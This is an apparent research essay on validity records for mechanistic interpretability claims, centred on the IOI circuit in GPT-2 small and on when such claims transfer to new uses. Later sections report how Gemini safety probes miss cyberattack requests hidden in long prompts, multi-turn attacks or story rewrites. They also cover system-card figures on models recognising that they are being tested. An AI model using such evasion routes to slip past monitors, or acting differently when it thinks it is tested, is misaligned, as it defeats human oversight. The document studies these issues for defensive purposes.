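Evidence from animal research supports the objection that checklists become box-ticking. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 studies from 2018 and found 18 that reported complying with the ARRIVE reporting guidelines. None of the 18 came close to complying. Three included a completed checklist, but some answers contradicted the papers or dismissed important items, such as the animals' health, as "not relevant".

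Lin and Liu accept that authors could fill an assumptions section with standard phrases, and they reply that reviewers should have guidance on telling real assumptions and tests from token ones. Lan and colleagues reply that passing a guideline should count as one piece of evidence about a study, never as proof that it is correct. Neither reply solves the problem of finding people to do the checking. Re-running code helps when an item can be computed, which is one reason to prefer "mean over 100 listed prompts" to "we used an appropriate baseline".

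Critics also argue that the field is too young for standards, or changes too fast. Lan and colleagues respond that early drafts would expose disagreements, and that the community could revise the drafts. They expect patching, steering and circuit discovery to outlast particular tools, as good programming habits have. This reply is more convincing for disclosure than for grading. A record of the replacement values used in an ablation stays useful even if researchers later change their minds about the best baseline, but a grade may have to be redone. The inconsistent tiers on the Mechanistic Validity site suggest that the grading rules, at least, are not ready for a journal or regulator to enforce.

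Some researchers see their work as engineering and do not think it should have to meet the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claims, so authors can avoid the requirements by describing their results more modestly. But it is hard to decide which papers qualify. Joshi and colleagues' labellers often disagreed about how strong a claim was.

The burden on small groups is a more practical concern. Writing down a baseline takes almost no work, but repeated searches, second models and outside experts can take more resources than the original study. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to contain only minimal requirements. If a technical obstacle prevents a test, they would record the added uncertainty instead of treating the study as a failure. A small group could then publish a narrow claim with several entries marked "not tested", and a group with more computing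 power could fill them in. Reviewers would have to accept those entries for this to be fair. If they reject papers because of them, authors will have a reason to leave them out.

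## A completed record for the indirect object identification circuit, tested against later findings

The IOI circuit is a good test of a validity record because Wang and colleagues described their work in detail and other researchers have since re-tested much of it. The record below has eleven fields, which combine the lists from earlier sections. The middle column contains only what Wang and colleagues reported, and the last column shows what they did not report.

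| Field | Entry from the original paper | Left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and its kind | On average over the prompts, 26 listed heads do most of the IOI task in three steps. The evidence comes from interventions. | Whether the claim also holds for individual prompts |
| Model | GPT-2 small. A first look at GPT-2 medium suggested a more complicated mechanism. | Other seeds; the models expected to match |
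| Inputs | 15 templates printed in full, two name orders, 100 first names, 20 places and objects, all single tokens | Number of prompts behind the circuit's score |
| Contrast inputs | The same templates with three unrelated names, averaged separately for each template | Number of texts in each average |
| Intervention | Averages in place of every head outside the circuit's stated positions; MLPs, LayerNorm and embeddings untouched | Scores under a second baseline; scores for connections |
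| Metric and averaging | Logit difference, averaged over prompts before comparing circuit and model | The circuit's score on a second metric |
| Score and spread | 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% | Spread across prompts; confidence interval; scores for each name order |
| Assumptions | Reasons for the choice of averages; missing checks on two types of head | Assumptions behind the causal claim, such as that the ablation opens no other pathway |
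| Rivals tested | A 13-head circuit with a gap of 0.1 | Random circuits of the same size; repeated searches |
| Known failures | Removing certain sets of heads leaves circuit and model 3.09 apart. When an added sentence repeats "Mary", the model favours "John" 23% of the time. | The circuit's own score on prompts with an added sentence |
| What would count against the claim | Three criteria: faithfulness, completeness and minimality | A cut-off for any of the three |

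Every row of the record has a blank. For example, Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation but reported only that it gave "noisy results in practice". They also used causal methods without stating what kind of causal claim they were making, and Lin and Liu coded the paper's abstract as only implicitly causal.

Minimality means that every head in the circuit contributes something. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads to remove first, so that also removing that head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. The test is lenient because they could choose a different set for each head.

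The entry on rivals is a bigger problem for the claim than it looks, because the 13-head circuit beat the published one on faithfulness. Its gap of 0.1 is about 3% of the model's logit difference, even though it leaves out the backup and negative name movers and the less clear-cut induction and duplicate token heads. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because it did better on completeness when they removed heads at random or by type. In the search for worst cases, the two circuits did about equally badly.

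### Checking the entries against the paper

The original paper gives two scores for the same circuit. The main text implies an average logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the model's 3.56, but an appendix table lists 2.62, or 74%, for the circuit with nothing removed. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. It might come from a different sample of prompts or contrast texts, since Miller and colleagues found that the score rises with the number of contrast texts. A careful record would list both figures.

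The main text describes every example as one person giving the other an object, but in two of the 15 templates the people argue and one of them then speaks.

Secondary accounts are less reliable still. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* assesses the IOI claim criterion by criterion and grades it "causally suggestive", the second of the site's five tiers. Several of its entries conflict with the original:

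| According to *Case Study* | In the original paper |
|---|---|
| Ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 87% | The circuit keeps 87% when everything else is ablated |
| The study includes a baseline of random components | The comparison is with the 13-head circuit |
| Removing head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by about 1.2 | Removing it from the circuit lowers the figure from 2.62 to 2.26 |
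| Nobody patched the link from duplicate token to S-inhibition heads | Path patching tested this link |
| Nobody looked at GPT-2 medium | A preliminary analysis appears in the discussion |

*Case Study* also omits the prompts with an added sentence. Some of these errors make the claim look stronger than it is and others make it look weaker, so correcting them could raise or lower the grade.

Language models are no safer as a source. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from GPT-5 that attributes the circuit to Anthropic, although the work came from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. GPT-5 also gave head 5.8 as a standard example of an induction head, but Wang and colleagues called that head "fuzzy" and gave 5.5 and 6.9 as their clear examples. Anyone who uses a model to fill in a record should check each entry against the original paper.

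### What later work confirmed and questioned

Much of the claim has held up. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traced the connections with a different method. The S-inhibition heads ranked first among inputs to the name movers' queries, which determine what a head looks for, but only tenth among inputs to the name movers' keys, which determine how other tokens match those queries. This matches the original account, in which S-inhibition heads affect the name movers through their queries.

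*Circuit Condensation* searched the unmodified model and found circuits of 61 to 82 heads, which included 25 of the 26 published heads. Further training to shrink the circuit left a median of 24 heads, including only 17 of the published 26, so the published list applies to one checkpoint. The broader pattern may extend to other models, since *Information Flow Routes* (2024) found similar routes for the task in OPT-125m, which has the same number of layers and heads.

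Other studies found rival circuits. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) compared six search methods on GPT-2 small. One method's 15 highest-ranked parts included 12 MLPs and none of the published heads, yet its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness. The high-ranked MLPs do not contradict Wang and colleagues' claim about heads, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP running. Another method's scores reappear exactly in an experiment that keeps 70% of the model, so the circuit that Seth and colleagues scored was probably also much larger than 15 parts, which weakens the challenge from its high scores.

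*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compares pairs of IOI mechanisms that share 64.2% of their parts but only 4.1% of their connections. The low overlap in connections is more informative, because each mechanism contains about 70% of all parts, and two random selections of that size would share about 54%.

A small lead in faithfulness score under mean ablation, the method in the original paper, is weak evidence that one circuit is better than another. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made variants of the published circuit by swapping some of its connections for others, keeping the size the same. They then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. The published circuit did so 99% of the time. When they compared it with its variants by faithfulness score, the worse circuit scored higher in 33.9% of pairs under mean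 ablation and in 4.4% under resampling. The check on new prompts also used resampling, which may give the resampling score an advantage.

### The back-test

The table below takes claims that later researchers revised and asks what a record would have changed. For claims other than those about IOI, suppose that the original researchers had filled in the same eleven fields. There are three possible outcomes:

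- Limit known: the completed record would already have contained the limit.
- Test prompted: a blank would have pointed to the test that exposed the problem, but not to its result.
- No difference: nothing in the record would have helped.

| Original claim | Later finding | Outcome | Deciding field |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IOI circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names | When both names repeat, the ablation gives the circuit the answer | Test prompted | Known failures: no score for the circuit |
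| The IOI circuit is 87% faithful | Ablating connections gives a median well over 100% | Test prompted | Intervention: no score for connections |
| The IOI circuit behaves like the model on its templates | On some ordinary prompts it picks the wrong name | Test prompted | Score: no spread |
| Two heads lower the scores of names | One of them suppresses repetition in general | Limit known | Inputs: only prompts with names |
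| Dropout causes backup heads | A model trained without dropout also compensates | No difference | No field covers the effects of training |
| Causal tracing shows which layer to edit | Tracing barely predicts where edits work | Limit known | Claim: about activations, not weights |
| Early to middle MLP layers recall facts | The peak hardly stands out with token replacement | Test prompted | Intervention: no second baseline |
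| A successful patch shows where a model stores a concept | The patch can work through a dormant pathway | Test prompted | Rivals: no control with random weights |
| A BERT neuron detects questions about songs | It has other apparent meanings in other texts | Limit known | Inputs: one collection of texts |
| Models bind entities by position | Two other mechanisms matter in longer lists | Limit known | Inputs: number of groups |
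| Induction heads account for most in-context learning | Other heads contribute more to few-shot accuracy | Test prompted | Metric: no second metric |
| A sparse autoencoder finds a model's basic features | The features change with dictionary size | Test prompted | Rivals: no repeat at another size |
| A steering vector produces a behaviour | On some datasets, about half of the inputs move the wrong way | Test prompted | Score: no spread |
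| A few heads carry the information about a task | In one model the vector kept improving up to half of all heads | Limit known | Model: few tested |
| Networks combine shuffles by multiplying matrices | Cosets explain much of the same evidence | No difference | Rivals: a blank does not supply the idea of cosets |
| Transformers add with the clock algorithm | Some use the pizza algorithm | Limit known | Model: one architecture |
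| Clock and pizza networks use different algorithms | Their activations have the same shape | No difference | The dispute is over what counts as the same algorithm |

The limit would have been known in six of the 17 cases, and a blank in the record would have prompted the right test in eight. In the other three, the record would have made no difference.

The record deserves only partial credit for the eight prompted tests. "Tested on 15 templates" limits the claim about the IOI circuit to those templates, but nothing in the record implies that the ablation would supply the answer on other prompts. The record also has more than a dozen unranked blanks, so a researcher with time for two or three tests would have had to guess which to run.

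A suggested test may also go unrun for a long time. In 2022, Wang and colleagues noted that when a prompt repeats both names, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and they suggested studying the circuit on such prompts. Nainani and colleagues published that study in 2024.

The six known limits are also less impressive than they look, because the original papers generally named their models and inputs somewhere. A record would have put each limit next to its claim, but readers might still have overlooked it.

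### A short version and what each version costs

The full table could go in an appendix, with a short version near the abstract. For the IOI circuit, the short version could read:

- Claim: in GPT-2 small, 26 listed heads keep 87% of the average logit difference between two names.
- Inputs: 15 listed templates with single-token names, in which only one name repeats.
- Intervention: every other head takes its average value from the same template with three unrelated names. MLPs run as normal.
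- Spread across prompts: not reported.
- Known failures: the circuit and the model can differ by up to 3.09 after the same heads are removed from both. The model often fails when the other name repeats as well, and the circuit is untested there.
- Untested: other baselines, metrics and seeds.

This version needs no new runs if the researchers saved the logits for every prompt. Otherwise, it takes one evaluation, meaning one pass of the circuit through all the test prompts, to fill in the spread. A rough estimate for the full version is:

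| Blank to fill | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Spread, name orders, second metric | 1 evaluation |
| Resampling, and both baselines applied to connections | 3 evaluations |
| Prompts with an added sentence about Mary or about John | 2 evaluations |
| Random circuits of the same size | 20 evaluations |
| Repeated searches | 3 searches, or 100 for a bootstrap |
| Another model | 1 search and 1 evaluation |

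The first four rows add up to 26 evaluations. Each uses 1,049 prompts, the number needed earlier to bound the 99th percentile, so the total is about 27,000 runs of the circuit. GPT-2 small is small enough that these runs take little compute.

Searches take longer, and their running times vary widely. Five of the six methods that Seth and colleagues timed on the IOI task took between 25 and 140 seconds, including two evaluations. The sixth, ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, took 3,322 seconds. In Conmy and colleagues' *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), ACDC took only 8 minutes, but with 50 prompts from a single template and a coarser division of the model. *PAHQ* (2025) gives about 3.5 hours for another method, Edge Pruning, and 22 minutes for a faster alternative.

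A bootstrap of 100 searches would take about 2.4 hours with one of the quick methods, at 87 seconds per search, or more than two weeks with Edge Pruning on a single GPU. Mahale's comparison of analysis choices needed 1,320 searches, which would take 22 to 44 hours at one or two minutes each, but the full record does not require that many. These times exclude working out what each head does, which Wang and colleagues did by hand.

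### A fair test of the record

The back-test relies on hindsight, because many of the record's fields were created in response to the same failures that the table counts as successes for the record. The cases were also chosen, and all of them are claims that someone revised, so the table cannot show how often a blank field would have led researchers to run a test that found nothing. Nobody has checked whether a second reader would assign the same outcomes.

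A fair test would use claims that nobody has yet re-tested:

1. Collect every circuit claim from several recent conferences.
2. Have two people fill in a record for each claim from the paper alone, compare their entries and publish the agreed version with a date.
3. Choose one transfer test for each claim, meaning a re-run of its evaluation under new conditions, such as other templates or another baseline. Fix the score that will count as a failure.
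4. Ask researchers to predict whether each claim will fail. For a random half of the claims they see the paper and the record, and for the other half only the paper.
5. Have a separate team run the tests without seeing the records or the predictions.

The record is useful if it makes the predictions more accurate, counting false alarms as errors. The study would need about 93 claims in each half, with one independent prediction per claim, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 70% at the 5% significance level.

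Mahale's study shows how to run such a test honestly. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, so that neither result could be presented as a surprise. A dated log records every departure from the plan and whether Mahale decided on it before or after seeing the affected result. The transfer tests could also use separate sets of prompts, as Geng and colleagues did. They used one set of 100 prompts to score circuits, a second to check their answers and a third to calculate the averages for ablation.

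## Deciding whether an existing claim can be reused

Someone who wants to build on another group's claim needs to know whether it holds under the conditions of one new use. They can find out in six steps:

1. List the conditions of the new use under the same fields as the claim's validity record.
2. Compare the two lists field by field.
3. For each mismatch, decide whether it could change the result.
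4. Set a pass mark for a transfer test, and decide what will happen if the claim fails.
5. Run the test on the mismatches that could matter.
6. Write down which later changes will call for another test.

If the original group published no record, the new user has to fill one in from the paper and treat each blank as a possible mismatch.

### Comparing the new use with the record

Suppose a team has fine-tuned GPT-2 small to complete sentences in customer emails, and the model sometimes picks the wrong person's name. The team wants to use the IOI circuit to find the fault.

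| Field | In the record | In the new use | Could the mismatch change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | A fine-tuned version | Yes. Fine-tuning preserved a circuit for another task, but training meant to shrink the IOI circuit replaced several of its heads. |
| Repeated names | Only one name repeats | Both names often repeat | Yes. The published connections are inadequate for such prompts. |
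| Length of names | One token | Often several tokens | Unknown, because nobody tested the circuit on such names |
| Intervention | Averages over three-name prompts | The same | No, if the team can write matching three-name emails |
| Metric | Logit difference between two names | Whether the model writes the right name | Yes. The model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still write another word. |
| Tolerance | An average shortfall of 13% | An explanation of individual mistakes | Yes. The average hides large errors on single prompts. |

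A mismatch can matter even when the claimed mechanism doesn't use whatever has changed. The three-step IOI procedure ignores the object that John gives, so a new list of objects ought to be harmless, but many of the circuit's worst failures involved a kiss or a necklace. Dismissing a mismatch because of the mechanism assumes that the claim is complete, which the transfer test is supposed to check. A measured result under similar conditions is a better reason to skip a test.

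### When a result carries over to a new population

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when scientists can apply an experimental result to a population they have not experimented on. They call an effect transportable if researchers can calculate it from the original experiment and observations of the new population, without a second experiment. Joshi and colleagues recommend this theory for deciding when interpretability conclusions transfer.

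Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles that doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the treatment raises the recovery rate in Los Angeles by 10 percentage points for younger people and 30 for older people.

| | Younger people | Older people | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 75% of people, effect 10 | 25% of people, effect 30 | 15 |
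| New York, if each group responds as in Los Angeles | 50% of people, effect 10 | 50% of people, effect 30 | 20 |
| New York, if older people respond differently | 50% of people, effect 10 | 50% of people, effect 4 | 7 |

If each group responds as it did in Los Angeles, the researchers only have to reweight the known effects by New York's age mix:

effect in New York = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20

If something about New York makes the treatment work less well in older people, reweighting still gives 20, but the true effect is 7. The age figures are the same whether or not this happens, so the researchers can't detect the problem from them. They would have to test the treatment on some older New Yorkers.

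Reweighting also fails if the researchers choose the wrong groups. Suppose they recorded language fluency instead of age. In Los Angeles, half the people are fluent, and half of the fluent people are older, while everyone else is younger. The average effect is then 20 points for fluent people and 10 for the rest. Suppose New Yorkers have the same ages as people in Los Angeles but are all fluent. Reweighting by fluency predicts an average effect of 20, but the true average is still 15, because fluency was associated with age in Los Angeles but didn't change how people responded.

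Prompt length could mislead researchers in the same way. If a steering vector works badly on long prompts only because those prompts contain code, its results grouped by length won't predict how it works on long prompts without code. Pearl and Bareinboim also show that the simple formula fails when the treatment itself changes which group people belong to. A steering study should therefore group its results by features of the prompt, such as language or topic, rather than by features of the steered answer, such as fluency.

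Even a correctly reweighted score can mislead. From Nainani and colleagues' figures, the IOI circuit's faithfulness is 90% on the original prompts and 129% on prompts that repeat both names. Reweighting their logit differences for an equal mix of the two gives 2.92 for the circuit and 2.80 for the model, a faithfulness of 104%. This is close to 100% only because the circuit's shortfall on the original prompts offsets its overshoot on the others.

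Pearl and Bareinboim use a selection diagram to record what differs between two populations. The diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect and a marker on every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. The researcher assumes that unmarked variables have the same mechanism in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) shows how to decide from any such diagram whether the result transfers. Nobody has a complete causal diagram of a large language model, so researchers who want to reuse an interpretability claim usually have to compare fields instead, and run a test wherever the diagram would have a marker.

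The theory also explains why general caveats are of little use to the next user. From "Our results may not generalise", a reader learns that there is a threat but not when they can rely on the result. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption invites criticism.

### A transfer test with a pass mark

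The email team should begin by reproducing the published score on the original model and prompts. The original paper lists two different scores for the circuit, so without this baseline the team couldn't tell a failed transfer from a difference in set-up. The team can then change only the model, then only the prompts, and finally both. The last test determines whether the team can use the claim, and the earlier tests help locate the cause if it fails.

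The criterion for reusing a claim has to suit the purpose. This team is trying to explain wrong names, so the circuit must output the same name as the model on emails that the model gets wrong. A high score across all emails could hide a failure on those emails, because the published circuit tends to give the right answer even when the model performs poorly.

A small test can be enough if the required match rate is modest. If the circuit matches the model on all of 29 randomly chosen emails, the team can be 95% confident that it matches on at least 90% of such emails. At the same confidence level, a match rate of at least 95% requires 59 emails without a mismatch, and a rate of at least 99% requires 299. The team has to fix the number of emails in advance. If it wants to allow one mismatch and still support a match rate of at least 90%, it needs 46 emails.

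The team should also decide beforehand what it will do if the claim fails. It could restrict the claim to emails in which only one name repeats, use its own emails to search for the missing connections, or abandon the circuit and look for the fault by changing the inputs. A failure outside the recorded conditions is worth publishing because it adds a new limit to the record.

### Probes that missed attacks in long prompts

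In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested reuse with the same model and task but different inputs. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model already computes these activations when it reads a prompt, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model to check the prompt.

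The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, and the attack prompts among these were under 10,000 tokens long. They then tested the probes on long prompts that combined a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
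| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, a weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within windows of 10 tokens, keeping the highest score | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, chosen by 20 separate heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

Averaging fails on long prompts because the harmless text dilutes the harmful request. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. The average is 2 in a 200-token prompt, which the probe flags, but −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, which it misses. A probe that keeps the highest score from any 10-token window scores both prompts 5.

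Keeping the highest score can cause false positives, because a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to score highly. This may be why the 20-head version caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. A transfer test that counted only missed attacks would have ranked this probe first.

Training on long prompts worked slightly better than using windows, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose the window design for their further experiments.

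An overall score would have hidden the attention probe's failure on long attacks, of which it missed nearly nine in ten. Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one figure, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe's combined error was 3.53%, slightly lower than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model used as a classifier.

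The researchers deliberately made the test prompts different from those used for training and for choosing the cut-off. For instance, they chose the cut-off using harmless prompts that were not about coding, then tested it on harmless prompts about coding. None of the prompts used to choose the cut-off were long, so a good score on them could not have shown that a probe would work on long inputs.

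The repair for long prompts did not fix all the other mismatches. The window probe still missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, although its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, about the same as the ordinary attention probe's 43.4%. Both probes did much better on known jailbreaks, of which the window probe missed 2.4%. Someone who reads only that the new design "generalises" can't tell which of these changes it can handle.

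Part of the solution was to rely less on the probe. Kramár and colleagues passed the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

### Explanations that changed from one year to the next

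*Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) audits explanations of models that predict maize yields from field-trial data. The explanations describe associations with weather and soil, not internal mechanisms, and the models are not language models. The audit is still useful here because it separates whether researchers get the same explanation again in the same setting from whether they get it in a new one. Someone deciding whether to reuse a claim can easily confuse the two.

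Each explanation gives a positive or negative weight to each of 16 environmental factors, such as heat and water availability. The more detailed kind explains how the environment changes the yield of one genetic type relative to another. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi compared explanations by the cosine similarity of their weights.

| Year | Similarity between explanations from resampled data in one setting | Similarity between that year and earlier years |
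|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.87–0.95 | 0.01 |
| 2021 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.36 |
| 2022 | 0.87–0.91 | 0.30 |
| 2023 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.18 |

Repeating the analysis within one setting gave similarities of 0.77 to 0.95, but comparing across years gave 0.01 to 0.36. A researcher who had only resampled the original data would have had good reason to trust the explanation.

Some of the explanations did hold across years. The detailed explanation for 2019 matched earlier years well, with a similarity of 0.82. Broader explanations of average yield at each site had a median similarity of 0.83 across years, and for grain moisture, even the detailed explanations reached 0.86. A broad claim may therefore be safe to reuse when a more detailed claim from the same data is not, but the level of detail alone doesn't determine whether a claim can be reused.

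The result also depended on how the researchers held back test data. The median similarity for the detailed yield explanations was 0.51 when they split the sites at random, regardless of year, and 0.30 when they used only past years to explain the next one. For a language model, the equivalent of the split by year would be to test a claim on templates, sources or checkpoints that weren't used to find it, because a random share of the original prompts is too similar to the rest.

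Before analysing the 2024 results, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi also predicted a similarity of 0.83 for the broad yield explanation, with a range from 0.76 to 0.94. They found 0.81. They made no numerical forecast for the detailed explanation because its past results had varied too much, and its similarity was 0.27. The audit can't show why the detailed explanations changed. Growing conditions may have differed, or refitting the models may have produced different weights. The audit also covers only one crop and six target years.

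### How much evidence each use needs

A claim that is good enough for one use can be too weak for another. The levels in this table are a judgement based on how serious the consequences of being wrong would be, and no standards body has adopted them.

| Use | What a false claim could cost | Evidence needed before reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a hypothesis | A wasted experiment | A record of the model, inputs and method |
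| Debugging | A fix that doesn't work | A transfer test on the failing cases, then a check that the fix changes the output |
| Monitoring | Missed cases and false alarms | Both error rates for each kind of expected input, including attempts to evade the monitor |
| Safety argument | The release of a dangerous model | Worst cases, tested rivals and a second method with different weaknesses |
| Legal filing | A regulator's decision based on a description that another analyst would contradict | All the evidence for a safety argument, an outside replication, and enough agreement across specifications to meet the filing criterion |

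Different uses also require different kinds of claims. A monitor can rely on a correlation, as the Gemini probes do, provided the correlation holds on the inputs the monitor receives. It doesn't need to identify the mechanism that makes a model comply with an attack. A team that wants to remove that mechanism needs causal evidence, even if the team is only debugging.

Safety arguments require the most care about what happens if a reused claim is wrong. Barez and colleagues' list of the risks of using interpretability for safety includes failure in deployment and false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding. If an interpretability finding is the only reason to think a model is safe, the whole argument fails when the finding is wrong, whereas other independent reasons would leave a weaker argument in place.

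### Interpretability findings in system cards

Anthropic has cited interpretability findings in several of its 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The conditions it stated for these findings vary from card to card.

Anthropic wrote in the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods while assessing the model's alignment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool from that audit. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward a faithful description. The researchers presented their audit findings as case studies and checked them with other methods,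 which is the kind of support a safety argument needs.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a related tool that Anthropic made from an earlier version of that model. The tool can invent content, but Anthropic treated a concept as well supported if it appeared consistently at several positions in a text. Consistency helps to rule out random errors but is less effective against systematic ones, which could appear at every position. The effect of the difference between the two model versions also needs a separate test.

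Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is more specific about the model. Its results come from the final versions unless it notes otherwise, and it states whether each test used Mythos 5, without the extra safeguards, or Fable 5, with them. This matters when reusing a result because the two share weights but behave differently on some requests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its safety argument into numbered claims and lists the limitations. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given the alignment assessment. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This structure lets a reader work out which conclusions would weaken if a finding about test awareness turned out to be wrong.

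According to the forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the November card for Mythos 5.2 gives such a finding: 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 means that internal evidence links the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

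Cheema objects that the wording leaves the true prevalence unclear, and that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour or in which direction. For a reader who wants to reuse the 43% to decide how far to discount the rest of the safety tests, the size and direction of that change matter more than the prevalence.

### What should trigger another test

A successful transfer test covers the conditions on the day someone ran it. The new user's record should name the changes that will require another one:

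- **A new checkpoint, including a fine-tuned version.** Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increased during training, so a measurement from an early checkpoint would have been out of date by the end.
- **A new kind of input.** The same awareness differed between groups of coding tasks and was lower in deployment settings.
- **A changed metric or cut-off.** *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives a figure of about 29% for transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 also requires the awareness to affect a choice, so the two figures do not show a rise of 14 points.
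- **A use with higher stakes.** A finding that was good enough for debugging needs more evidence before it goes into a safety argument.
- **A correction to the original claim or to its method.** The new user has to check whether the correction affects the conditions they rely on.

Software can detect some of these changes. If a probe's record lists 10,000 tokens as the longest prompt tested, the system can send longer prompts to a slower classifier until someone has tested the probe on them. The classifier needs testing too. In Kramár and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks, while the cheaper Flash Lite missed 55.4%.
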